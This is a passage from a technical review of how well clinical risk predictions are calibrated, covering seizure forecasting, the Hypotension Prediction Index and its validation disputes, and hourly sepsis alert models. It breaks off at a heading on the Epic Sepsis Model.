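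The study measured accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, but did not check whether the predicted probabilities matched how often seizures followed. The probabilities are probably far too high for everyday use, because the training data contained equal amounts of preictal and ordinary EEG.

*CLSP-REQA* deals with a different problem, which is that a loose electrode can produce a confident forecast. A small network gives each ten-second window a signal quality q between 0 and 1, and the system combines it with the seizure probability p to give a confidence c:

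- c = p if q is above 0.8;
- c = p × q^1.5 if q is between 0.5 and 0.8;
- c = p × q, but never more than 0.3, if q is 0.5 or lower.

The system raises an alert at 0.6 and recommends immediate intervention, such as brain stimulation, at 0.8. A window with poor signal can therefore trigger neither the alert nor the recommendation. Its developers chose both cut-offs by hand and compared the result with temperature scaling and with an isotonic regression that used both p and q.

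| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Highest confidence in the worst tenth of signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.727 | 0.097 | 0.207 | 0.995 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.727 | 0.057 | 0.200 | 0.943 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.739 | 0.046 | 0.193 | 0.815 |
| Confidence cap | 0.742 | 0.052 | 0.191 | 0.300 |

The cap had the best Brier score by a small margin, but isotonic regression had a slightly lower ECE. Only the cap guarantees low confidence when the signal is poor.

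That guarantee applies to alarms, and it makes the probabilities less accurate. Half the windows in the data were preictal, and q was almost uncorrelated with whether a window was preictal. About half of the windows with poor signal should therefore have been followed by a seizure, but the system gave all of them 30% or less, which was at least 20 points too low on average. In a continuous recording from a patient with one seizure a day, only 2% of windows would fall in the 30 minutes before a seizure, so a reading of 30% from a useless signal would be far too high. When the signal carries no information, the forecast should be based on other evidence, such as the patient's usual seizure rate.

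The rule can also suppress good warnings. In the one patient whose trace the paper plots, the quality q stayed near 0.5 before the seizure. At that quality, even a seizure probability of 100% gives a confidence of at most 35%, which is too low for an alert.

### Forecasts from simulated futures

Some forecasting models learn to predict the next step from the steps so far, then generate many possible futures one step at a time. If a patient becomes ill within an hour in 120 of 1,000 simulated futures, the forecast is 12%. The same model can forecast over any horizon this way, so it doesn't need a separate output for each one.

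Small errors add up over time. If a patient's true chance of deteriorating is 2% each hour but the simulator uses 1%, the true risk over 24 hours is 38%, while the simulator's estimate is 21%.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Monte Carlo Framework for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Sequence Prediction*, found this kind of overconfidence in simulators trained with ordinary log loss. They tested the simulators on people's moves in five video games and on invented health histories. Calibration was worst at the first few steps, and those errors carried forward because each simulated step is the input to the next. In five of the six datasets, the simulators' 90% intervals for when an event would happen contained the true time in less than half of cases.

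Their remedy is to add a penalty on large logits to the training loss, with a different strength λ_i at each step i:

loss = Σ [−ln p(y_i | earlier steps) + λ_i × ‖z_i‖],

where z_i is the vector of logits at step i and ‖z_i‖ is its length. Large logits produce extreme probabilities, so the penalty restrains overconfidence. Yang and colleagues tune the penalties for the first three steps one after another, use a single value for a few more steps, and then set the penalty to zero. In one game, penalising only the first six steps, or 0.2 seconds of play, improved calibration for about five seconds.

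On the invented health histories, the varying penalty reduced the average ECE from 0.150 to 0.076, compared with 0.097 for a penalty of constant strength. It had a lower ECE than the constant penalty on five of the six datasets, and AUROC hardly changed. The 90% intervals then contained the true time in 69% to 92% of cases. Yang and colleagues did not test the method on EEG or real patients' records.

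## The Hypotension Prediction Index in the operating room

Low blood pressure, or hypotension, is common during surgery, so researchers who forecast it have far more events to study than those who forecast seizures. The usual measure is mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The studies below count an episode of hypotension when this pressure stays below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Patients who have such episodes are more likely to suffer kidney injury afterwards, though researchers have not settled whether the low pressure causes the injury.

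Edwards Lifesciences, an American medical device company, sells software meant to warn of these episodes a few minutes ahead. Every 20 seconds, the software calculates the Hypotension Prediction Index, a number from 0 to 100, from the shape of the arterial pressure wave, which is measured by a catheter in the wrist or a cuff on the finger. The underlying model is a logistic regression with 23 inputs, which its developers picked from 3,022 features of the wave and about 2.6 million combinations, according to *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022). An alarm sounds at 85. If the index stays there for 40 seconds, a pop-up window suggests treatment.

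Doctors and researchers often read the index as the percentage chance of hypotension, but it has no stated time horizon. The developers trained it on samples taken 5, 10 and 15 minutes before an episode, and a higher value is supposed to mean both that hypotension is more likely and that it will come sooner. Anyone checking its calibration therefore has to choose a horizon first.

### Event rates in 305 patients

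Maheshwari, Buddi and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms*, ran the algorithm on finger-cuff recordings of past noncardiac operations on 305 adults, so no anaesthetist saw the index during surgery. For every 20-second sample, they checked whether a hypotensive episode occurred in the next 15 minutes. Four of the eight authors worked for Edwards.

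| Index | Samples | Samples with hypotension within 15 minutes | Event rate | Median time to the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 57,983 | 5,715 | 9.9% | 9.7 min |
| 10–19 | 32,581 | 5,689 | 17.5% | 9.0 min |
| 20–29 | 25,082 | 6,882 | 27.4% | 8.7 min |
| 30–39 | 23,286 | 9,635 | 41.3% | 8.3 min |
| 40–49 | 10,182 | 5,562 | 54.7% | 7.4 min |
| 50–59 | 6,239 | 3,843 | 61.7% | 7.3 min |
| 60–69 | 5,382 | 3,601 | 67.1% | 6.7 min |
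| 70–79 | 4,598 | 3,396 | 74.1% | 6.7 min |
| 80–89 | 5,127 | 4,091 | 79.9% | 6.0 min |
| 90–99 | 15,726 | 14,007 | 89.2% | 2.7 min |
| 100 | 5,728 | 5,690 | 100% | 0 min |

The index is fairly well calibrated on these figures. Its ECE is 0.048, assuming the average reading in each band is the midpoint (4.5 for the lowest band, 14.5 for the next, and so on). The largest gap is ten points, in the 40–49 band. Readings below 70 are somewhat too low and readings above 80 are about five points too high, so the index is slightly too extreme.

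Maheshwari and colleagues calculated their uncertainty intervals by resampling whole patients, which is necessary when the samples in a stream are correlated. The interval for the 30–39 band is 38.0% to 44.8%. If the band's 23,286 samples were independent, the interval would be 40.7% to 41.9%, so the samples provide about as much information as 800 independent ones.

The agreement depends on the 15-minute horizon. In the 30–39 band, half of the episodes came within 8.3 minutes and a quarter within 5.3. A reading of 35 slightly understates the chance of an episode within 15 minutes, but the chance within about five minutes is only 10%. In the 90–99 band, hypotension follows within 15 minutes 89% of the time, but within 2.7 minutes only about 45% of the time.

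The index shows 100 when hypotension is already present, so the last row isn't a forecast, and the median and both quartiles of the time to the episode are zero. The 5,728 samples at 100 average 2.9 minutes for each of the 649 episodes, which fits the median episode length of two minutes. These samples barely affect the ECE, but they make the index look better in any figure that pools all readings above 85.

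### More positive samples than the episodes allow

The third column of the table adds up to 68,111 samples, about twice as many as are possible with 649 episodes. A 15-minute window holds 45 samples, so at most 649 × 45 = 29,205 samples can fall in the windows before the episodes. Adding the 5,690 samples at 100 raises the limit to 34,895.

The total number of samples does not explain the excess of positives. At three a minute, 191,914 samples come to an average of 210 minutes per patient, close to the median operation time of 202 minutes. The excess also appears in both arms of the trial that supplied the recordings. The 90–99 band alone contains too many positives, because a quarter of its 14,007 samples, or about 3,500, came within a minute of an episode, but the 649 episodes have only about 1,950 samples in the minute before they start.

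A looser definition of an episode in this one analysis could explain the excess. If Maheshwari and colleagues counted every dip below 65 mmHg, even one lasting 20 seconds, they would have found many more episodes. Their methods section describes no such change.

The discrepancy matters for calibration because the average reading in the table is about 32%. If only 34,895 samples were truly positive, the average event rate would be at most 18% and the ECE at least 0.14, three times the value from the published counts. The table therefore shows good calibration only for whatever kind of episode the analysis actually counted.

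The paper's other main result supports the same conclusion. The paper reports a positive predictive value of 83% for samples above 85, after an adjustment for treated patients that should raise the figure. The table has no such adjustment, so its figure should be lower, but it implies about 90%, or 88% without the samples at 100.

### How often an alarm is right

In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) counted alarms, which are what an anaesthetist responds to. They used recordings from 91 patients in Amsterdam, with 448 episodes of hypotension in 352 hours of surgery. Again, nobody saw the index during the operations. An alarm counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

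Alerts that sounded when the index first reached 85 were correct 30.6% of the time. Pop-up alerts, which require 40 seconds at 85 or above, were correct 55.6% of the time. Both kinds missed about 1% of hypotensive episodes, and the average warning time was 2.4 minutes for the first kind and 2.6 minutes for the pop-ups.

These percentages imply roughly 1,450 first alerts, or four an hour, of which about 1,000 were false. If the 40-second wait removed no true alerts, it removed about two-thirds of the false ones, which therefore lasted less than 40 seconds.

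Several differences explain the gap between 83% in Cleveland and 30.6% in Amsterdam, and a related paper makes it possible to separate some of them. In *A comparison between invasive and noninvasive measurement of the Hypotension Prediction Index*, Rellum, Kho and colleagues (2024) analysed 80 patients from the same Amsterdam study and looked for hypotension within 20 minutes of an alert that had lasted at least a minute.

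| What counts as one prediction at 85 | Patients | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Every new alert, which must last until hypotension | Amsterdam, 91 | 30.6% |
| Alerts that last 40 seconds, same rule | Amsterdam, 91 | 55.6% |
| Alerts that last a minute, with hypotension within 20 minutes | Amsterdam, 80 | 61.7% |
| Every 20-second sample, with hypotension within 15 minutes | Cleveland, 305 | 83% |

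The first step, 25 points, comes from how alarms are counted. A 20-second flicker counts as a whole alarm in the first row but as one sample among thousands in the last. The second step, 6 points, comes mostly from the definition of a correct alarm. An alert that switches off for 20 seconds just before an episode and then comes back counts as one wrong alarm and one right one under the stricter rule, but as two right ones under the looser rule. The last step, 21 points, combines the effect of counting samples instead of alarms with the effects of different patients, a different sensor, a different treatment of rising pressures and the unexplained positives. Counting therefore accounts for 25 to 46 of the 52 points.

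Scoring every prediction can give a lower positive predictive value than grouping predictions into separate time windows. In *Hypotension Prediction*, a master's thesis on intensive-care patients, Ligtenberg (2021) scored the same recordings both ways and got 0.41 for individual predictions and 0.83 for time windows. Removing a 30-minute washout period from the first method raised its value to 0.64.

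The published interval for the pop-up alerts, 55.4% to 55.8%, is far too narrow. With about 800 alerts, it would be about seven points wide even if every alert were independent. Rellum and colleagues probably calculated it for the average of their 2,000 resamples, when it should show how much the resamples varied. Their 2024 paper gives a more believable interval of 54.6% to 68.4% around its estimate of 61.7%.

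Van der Ven, Terwindt and colleagues (2021) checked alarm-level calibration at other thresholds in *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients*, which covered 41 intensive care patients with COVID-19. They plotted the rate of hypotension after an alarm against the alarm threshold, with the diagonal for comparison. Hypotension followed 43% of alarms at a threshold of 50, 63% at 85 and 83% at 95. Each rate covers every alarm at or above its threshold, so a calibrated index's curve would lie above the diagonal throughout. This curve falls below it from a threshold of 30 upward, so the readings are too high by more than they would seem if the plot were read as a reliability diagram. The exact rates are uncertain because one patient had 177 of the 1,454 episodes.

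The difference matters for the decision to treat. If an anaesthetist believes that 85 means an 85% chance and treats only from that point on, the rule in the first section implies that this makes sense if a needless treatment does almost six times as much harm as a needed one does good. If only 30.6% of first alerts are right, treating at every one of them makes sense only if a needless treatment does less than half as much harm as a needed one does good. The anaesthetist can't tell from the number on the screen which of these trade-offs they are making.

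### A pressure alarm that does as well

In 2025, Rellum and colleagues also tested a much simpler warning, an alarm that sounds when mean arterial pressure falls below a fixed threshold set higher than 65 mmHg.

| Alert | Share right | Average warning | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index reaches 85 | 30.6% | 2.4 min | 1.1% |
| Pressure falls below 72 mmHg | 27.3% | 2.2 min | 0.8% |
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 2.6 min | 1.1% |
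| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | 50.2% | about the same | 0.5% |

A pressure alarm at 75 mmHg gave a longer warning, 3.5 minutes, but only 20.5% of its alerts were correct. With the same 40-second delay, the pressure alarm at 72 came close to the pop-up alerts on every measure. Realistic uncertainty intervals would extend several points on either side, so the five-point difference in the share of correct alerts may be chance. Rellum and colleagues still prefer the pop-ups for now, because existing monitors don't offer a pressure alarm with a delay and nobody has tested one in a trial.

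Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, got almost the same result in 100 other patients. The index alarm was right 31.9% of the time, and an alarm at 72 mmHg was right 32.9% of the time. An alarm at 73 mmHg agreed with the index alarm 97% of the time. For hypotension within five minutes, the AUROC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for the current pressure.

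### The selection-bias argument

Enevoldsen and Vistisen had proposed a reason for this similarity two years earlier. They started from a curve in the original 2018 paper on the index, which showed that at one threshold the index caught more than 60% of episodes with a specificity of about 100%, meaning almost no false warnings. They doubted that anyone could predict low blood pressure during surgery with such certainty.

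They attribute this to how the developers chose their examples. A positive example was a sample taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment. A negative example was the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. So a sample with a pressure of 72 mmHg could be a positive example but never a negative one.

Suppose real operations include 1,000 moments with a pressure of 72 mmHg, and hypotension follows 250 of them within ten minutes. After the other 750, the pressure recovers or stays at 72, but none of these moments qualifies as a negative example, so the training data at 72 mmHg contain only the 250 positive examples. A model that fits these data well gives a probability near 100% at that pressure, when the true figure is 25%.

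The base-rate correction from the constructed example can't repair this, because it assumes that negative examples were dropped at random, and the developers removed every one in a particular range of pressures. Recalibration on ordinary recordings could bring the reading at 72 mmHg back to 25%, but it could not recover what the model failed to learn. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the index makes little use of its other features when the pressure is below 75, because pressure alone perfectly predicted the outcome in that range of the training data. They call this speculation, since Edwards has not published the formula.

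The same selection inflates test results. A simple method that extends the line through two recent pressure readings reached an AUROC of 0.93 on examples chosen this way. In Ligtenberg's data, scoring backward from each episode gave the alarm at 85 a positive predictive value of 1.00. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the share of alarms that are correct at each level of sensitivity. In the forward analysis, this area fell from 0.82 to 0.31 when the pressure limit for a negative example was lowered from 75 to 65 mmHg.

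Enevoldsen and Vistisen found eight later validation studies. Three, including one by Maheshwari and colleagues, calculated AUROC from examples selected in the same way. Three more had similarly skewed curves but did not clearly describe how examples were selected. A study of cardiac and vascular surgery that avoided the problem reported an AUROC of 0.77, based on only 77 episodes.

They also object to selecting cases and controls, because the researcher then decides how common hypotension is in the test. The original paper reported that 93.2% of readings above 39 were correct, and the cardiac study reported 12.6% for readings above 85, but neither percentage is the chance of hypotension for a patient in surgery. They suggest measuring how often hypotension occurs 3 to 10 minutes after an alarm, and what share of hypotensive episodes had an alarm 3 to 10 minutes beforehand.

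Only one of the eight studies, co-written by Vistisen, compared the index with the current blood pressure. The index did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.81. *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (Vistisen and Enevoldsen, 2024) describes an erratum that retracted the main conclusion of a validation study. That was probably the same study, since *Pharmacokinetic State Space Models for Unbiased Prediction of Haemodynamic Collapse* (2026) lists an erratum to it among its references.

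### The manufacturer's reply

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, answered the criticism with data from nine earlier studies, covering 2,022 patients, 24,654 episodes and about 4.2 million samples. Five of the fourteen authors were Edwards employees when the paper came out. The team scored the same recordings twice, first with the original selection and then with a forward analysis that kept every sample outside an episode and excluded no range of pressures.

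| Time ahead | Index, original selection | Index, forward analysis | Pressure alone, forward analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index remains a good predictor. They are right that the selection inflated the AUROC only a little, by 0.034 at five minutes and almost nothing at fifteen. But the last column supports the critics' main point. The current pressure, which every anaesthetist can already see, ranked moments at least as well as the index at all three horizons, though the differences are within the margin of error.

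An AUROC above 0.9 is also easier to reach than it sounds, because most samples come from patients whose pressure is far above 65 mmHg, and any method that uses pressure ranks those as lower risk than the few close to the limit. The selection problem mainly concerns patients between 65 and 75 mmHg, where the anaesthetist has to decide whether to act. It would make readings too high in that range, and AUROC doesn't measure that. The results for individual alarms fit this prediction better than the table of event rates does, and the unexplained positives are in the table.

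Vistisen and Enevoldsen argue that the index needs a new validation or a complete rebuild, and that it should have to outperform a free alarm set at 70 to 75 mmHg.

### Pressures that rise after an alarm

Researchers studying the index have to decide how to handle cases where an alarm sounds, the anaesthetist gives a drug and blood pressure rises, because the drug may have prevented the predicted hypotension. Recordings rarely show when treatment happened, so researchers infer it from the pressure. They typically assume treatment if the pressure rises by at least 5 mmHg within 20 seconds, or 8 mmHg within two minutes, from below 70 or 75 mmHg. Most studies then drop the affected data.

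Suppose that of 100 alarms, 50 are followed by hypotension, 20 by a sudden rise in blood pressure, and 30 by neither. The share of correct alarms is 50% if the rises count as false alarms and 70% if they count as prevented episodes. Excluding the rises gives 50/80, or 62.5%, which assumes that the treated patients would have become hypotensive as often as the rest.

But the rule doesn't distinguish a drug from other causes of rising pressure, such as a surgical incision, a change in the depth of anaesthesia or the patient recovering without treatment. When Maheshwari and colleagues checked the medical records, they found an incision or a dose of a pressure-raising drug in the previous five minutes for only 46% of the sudden rises. They counted the alarms before those rises as correct and dropped the others. If half of the 20 rises in the example were recoveries that would have happened anyway,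 those ten alarms were false, and dropping only the other ten gives 50/90, or 56%.

Since a sudden rise almost always means that no episode followed, the rule removes far more apparent false alarms than correct ones. It would improve the measured performance even of an alarm that went off at random. It distorts a comparison between two alarms less, as long as the same rule is applied to both. This is one reason to trust the similarity between the index and the pressure alarm more than the percentage for either.

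Maheshwari and colleagues point out that a clean test would require doctors to watch the pressure fall without treating it, which would be unethical. Davies and colleagues repeated their forward analysis with a stricter rule for presumed treatment and again with no exclusions, so readers can at least see how much the results depend on the exclusion rule.

### How an index can be calibrated and still add little

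A monitor could consist only of a lookup table that lists, for every value of mean arterial pressure, how often hypotension followed within 15 minutes in a large set of recordings. It might show 3% at 90 mmHg and 40% at 72 mmHg. On similar patients, this monitor would be well calibrated, and its AUROC would be as high as that of the pressure itself. But someone who can see the pressure would learn nothing new from the monitor about which patients are in danger.

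A reliability diagram can't distinguish this monitor from one that detects early signs of trouble in the pressure wave, and a Brier score can do so only when compared with the right reference. From the counts for the 305 patients, the index has a Brier score of about 0.154, a third lower than the 0.229 for a constant forecast of the base rate. That forecast ignores the patient, so the lookup table is the useful reference, but the published figures don't allow that comparison.

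Part of the dispute is how closely the index depends on the current blood pressure. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a review, cites a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and the simultaneous pressure in a study of 100 surgical patients, and calls the relationship a mirror effect. Davies and colleagues report that pressure explains 77% of the variation in the index, so the index may also reflect other information. The two figures are compatible because rank correlation measures only how consistently the index rises as the pressure falls, while the 77% appears to measure the fit of a straight line. An index that stays near 0 at high pressures, climbs steeply around 72 mmHg and levels off near 100 would follow the pressure perfectly and still fit a straight line poorly.

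Rellum and colleagues found that patients with the same index value could have quite different pressures, and they suggest that the algorithm may recognise changes in the wave. That is possible, but the variation could also be noise. Researchers could check by taking all the moments at one pressure, say 72 mmHg, and splitting them by index value. If hypotension followed 40% of the time whether the index was 75 or 90, the extra features would not improve prediction at that pressure. If it followed 25% of the time at 75 and 55% at 90, the index would give the anaesthetist information that the pressure alone does not.

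Even a pure lookup table could be of some use, because a percentage is easier to interpret than a pressure for someone who doesn't know how often 72 mmHg leads to hypotension. But this is the only use that requires the percentage to be accurate, and the alarm studies suggest that it isn't accurate at an index value of 85.

### Trials of treatment guided by the index

A poorly calibrated alarm can still help patients if it makes doctors act sooner. Enevoldsen and Vistisen counted four randomised trials by 2022, three of which found less hypotension when doctors followed the index. In one of these, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, anaesthetists treated about half of 99 patients whenever the index reached 85. The standard measure of low pressure, the shortfall below 65 mmHg averaged over the whole operation, was 0.16 mmHg in that group and 0.50 mmHg under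 standard care. But the treated group also showed signs of overtreatment, spending more time with high blood pressure and receiving more phenylephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels.

The largest of the four trials, with 214 patients, found no reduction in hypotension. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* lists three possible reasons: the warnings came too late, the treatment instructions were complicated, and some anaesthetists ignored the alerts.

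Reducing hypotension would matter most if it also reduced complications. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial so far. Patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan were assigned either to standard care or to a protocol that called for fluids or drugs when the index went above 80. Edwards supplied no products and had no part in running the trial. Among the 917 patients analyzed, moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the standard group (risk ratio 0.89, interval 0.54 to 1.49). Overall complication rates were similar, at 31.9% in the index group and 29.7% in the standard group, and the median stay was six days in each.

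The groups differed mainly in treatment. In the index group, 89.1% of patients received drugs to support blood pressure, compared with 76.9% under standard care. Among patients given ephedrine, the most common of these drugs, the median dose was 30 mg in the index group and 18 mg under standard care.

This trial can't show whether the index failed as a predictor, because Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not assess hypotension during surgery and had little information on how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. They designed the trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but it occurred in only 7% of the standard group, so the trial was less able to detect a benefit than they intended. The interval includes both a reduction of almost half and an increase of half. Nearly half of the standard group had advanced monitoring of blood flow, which may have narrowed the difference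 in care between the groups.

*Beyond the numbers* (Da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the trial, suggests several explanations for its result. Experienced hospitals may already have been controlling blood pressure well. Low pressure may be a marker of frail patients and difficult operations, in which case preventing it would do little for the kidneys. The extra drugs may also have reduced blood flow to the kidneys even as they raised the pressure.

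*Year in Review 2025* describes a smaller trial that measured both steps. Habicher and colleagues assigned 150 patients having lung surgery to standard care or to treatment when the index reached 70. The index group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but 5 of 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care. With so few cases, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on kidney injury in either direction.

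The choice of comparison also affects what a trial can show about the index. In *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, which analysed 96 women having caesarean sections, the average shortfall below 65 mmHg was 0.24 mmHg with the index and 1.67 mmHg with ordinary non-invasive monitoring. The index group also had a finger cuff that can measure pressure continuously, so closer monitoring alone could explain part of the benefit. None of these trials gave the comparison group the same treatment protocol with a 72 mmHg alarm in place of the index.

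## Sepsis alerts that rescore patients every hour

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Delaying treatment raises the risk of death, so many hospitals run software that uses each patient's chart to estimate, at least once an hour, the risk that sepsis is about to start. Nothing at the bedside shows the moment sepsis begins, whereas an anaesthetist can see a hypotensive episode begin on a pressure trace. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct when sepsis started before they can check the estimates.

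### From an onset time to hourly labels

Suppose the reconstruction puts a patient's onset at 8 p.m. and the horizon is six hours. The hourly readings from 2 p.m. to 7 p.m. then count as positive and all earlier ones as negative. Researchers usually leave out the readings from 8 p.m. on. All readings from a patient who never gets sepsis count as negative.

The newer studies below use Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score of organ failure. Charts don't record suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from orders for antibiotics and cultures, which are lab tests for microbes.

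Sepsis-3 does not fix the onset time. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three definitions of onset on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital: the rise in SOFA, the first suspicion of infection, or whichever came first. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 867 to 2,178 across the three. The choice also changes which hours count as positive. Suppose the six hours before onset are labeled positive, a doctor orders a culture at 10 a.m., and SOFA rises at 4 p.m. The positive hours then run from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. under the first definition and from 4 a.m. to 9 a.m. under the second. A risk estimate of 30% at 6 a.m. would be a false alarm under the first and a timely warning under the second.

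The sepsis definition also changed the AUROC more than the choice of model did. The weakest of three models scored 0.844 under the most favourable definition, higher than the best model's 0.829 under the least favourable one. Much of the difference between definitions arose because the study excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of admission, and each definition excluded different people. When Cohen and colleagues applied the strictest exclusion to every definition, the gaps shrank.

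Doctors who judge the patients directly often disagree with the criteria. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* found that the criteria had a sensitivity of about 55% for sepsis onset, mostly because they detected it late or not at all, and a specificity of about 92%. If a tenth of patients truly have sepsis, criteria with those error rates label 12.7% of patients as septic, and only 43% of those labels are right. A model can be perfectly calibrated to such labels while its predictions are far from the probability that a doctor would confirm sepsis.

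Do and colleagues changed the definition again because their Berlin records contained no culture results. They inferred a suspected infection when a patient received antibiotics at least once every 24 hours for at least three days, and dated the onset to a rise in SOFA between 48 hours before the first dose and 24 hours after it. Only 74% of the sepsis cases in their American training data involved antibiotics for three days or more, so about a quarter would not have met the Berlin definition.

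### Three ways to score one model

Their model is a temporal convolutional network, which combines data from a patient's past hours through layers of filters that use no later data. They trained it on 67,056 intensive-care stays from the Boston hospital and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in eight Berlin units. Sepsis occurred in 10.3% of the Berlin stays. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

Those two figures come from continuous evaluation, which scores every hourly reading before onset and weights the readings so that long stays don't dominate. Do and colleagues compared it with two other common strategies.

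Fixed-horizon evaluation takes one reading per patient, six hours before onset, and gave an AUROC of 0.61 in Berlin. Clinicians couldn't choose that reading in practice because they don't know when sepsis will start. Patients without sepsis have no onset, so researchers must choose a substitute time. If they use the last hour of the record, the reading comes from just before discharge, when most patients are doing well and are easy to classify. Onset matching is fairer. It pairs each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and cuts the record at the same number of hours after admission as the septic patient's onset. On the American test data, matching lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14.

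Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest reading, to imitate an alarm that goes off once. Its AUROC in Berlin was similar to the continuous one, but this AUROC depends heavily on length of stay. If a well patient's readings jump above 50% at random in 1% of hours, the chance of at least one jump is 21% in a one-day stay and 82% in a seven-day stay. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than septic patients had before onset, so their peaks were too high and the AUROC was too low. Onset matching raised the AUROC by 0.08 in Berlin.

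The strategies also compare the model's estimates with different outcomes. The model estimates the chance of onset within six hours, but peak scoring compares the highest of those estimates with whether sepsis occurred at any point in the stay. Even if the model is calibrated for onset within six hours, there is no reason to expect it to be calibrated for sepsis over the whole stay.

### What a Brier score of 0.04 to 0.09 can show

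Do and colleagues call the model's probabilities in Berlin reasonably calibrated, citing Brier scores of 0.04 to 0.09 depending on the strategy, but those scores look low only because sepsis is uncommon.

Someone who gave every patient a 10.3% chance, without looking at any data, would score 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.092. A perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.67 would do only slightly better, at about 0.089 if its scores followed bell curves. We therefore can't use a score of 0.09 to tell a well-calibrated model from giving every patient the same probability.

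The 0.04 probably comes from continuous evaluation, where the base rate is lower. The 4,134 septic stays have at most six positive hours each, or 24,804 in total. The other 35,998 patients stayed for a median of one day, or roughly 860,000 negative hours in total. At most about 3% of all hours are therefore positive, and a constant forecast of 3% would score 0.028, better than 0.04. Do and colleagues counted every patient equally for their main measures, which raises the base rate because a septic patient's record stops at onset. If onset typically came 15 hours after admission, 40% of a septic patient's hours would be positive, the base rate would be about 4%, and the constant forecast would score 0.04.

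The scores also come from a model that had already been recalibrated on Berlin outcomes. Do and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression on 80% of the Berlin data, applied it to the other 20%, and rotated the split five times. This is a sound way to recalibrate, but it nearly guarantees good average calibration at the same hospital, even for a model whose predictions contain no information.

A hospital that installed the model without this step would see much higher probabilities, because the class weights used in training inflate the model's raw readings, as the constructed example explained. Roughly 1% of the American training hours were positive, so a raw reading of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 8%, as it did for the seizure monitor trained on balanced data. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) developed the model in an earlier study, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre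 Applications*, and found that almost all sepsis probabilities were below 25% after isotonic regression.

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports the comparison missing here, between a model and a constant forecast, for deaths in intensive care. Its model was also trained on balanced classes. On patients from other hospitals, the model's Brier score before recalibration was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 for a forecast that gave every patient the same probability.

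Do and colleagues could have shown more by drawing a reliability diagram before and after the correction. *FIRST-ICU*, which forecasts hourly treatments in intensive care, reports reliability curves and an ECE alongside its Brier scores. For sepsis, one diagram would not be enough, because the risk depends so much on time since admission. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers three hospitals near Boston and reports that 759 of 1,049 sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, or about 63 an hour, compared with about four an hour over the next three days. As with the constructed seizure monitor, errors early and late in a stay could cancel out in an overall diagram. Separate diagrams for the first 12 hours, the rest of the first day and each later day would reveal them.

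Splitting by type of patient would matter as much. In Berlin, 20% of patients who were on a ventilator at some point had sepsis, compared with 5% of the rest. A model that gave both groups 10% would pass an overall calibration check. The groups should reflect whether the patient was on a ventilator at the time of the reading, since sepsis itself puts some people on one. A diagram that counts each patient once, for example at the first reading above 10%, would show how often staff find sepsis when they respond. Berlin has more than enough cases for all of these checks, provided the uncertainty bands come from resampling patients.

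### Alarms at 80% sensitivity

Do and colleagues also worked out how often the model would sound if hospitals set its threshold to reach 80% sensitivity.

| Hospital data | Patients | Alarms per hour | Alarms per hour with a 4-hour silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | With sepsis | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| American | Without sepsis | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Berlin | With sepsis | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Berlin | Without sepsis | 0.55 | 0.14 |

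In Berlin, the model would sound an alarm in more than half of all hours for patients who never developed sepsis, so twelve such patients would produce between six and seven alarms an hour. If 3% of hours are followed by sepsis within six hours, an alarm raises the chance of sepsis in that window from 3% to only about 4%.

The silence stops repeat alarms for four hours after each one, which cuts the twelve patients' total to about 40 a day. But it removes true and false alarms in nearly the same proportion. Patients with sepsis had 1.3 times as many alarms as the others, with or without the silence. Do and colleagues' decision-curve analysis found limited net benefit in Berlin, which fits these rates.

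### The Epic Sepsis Model

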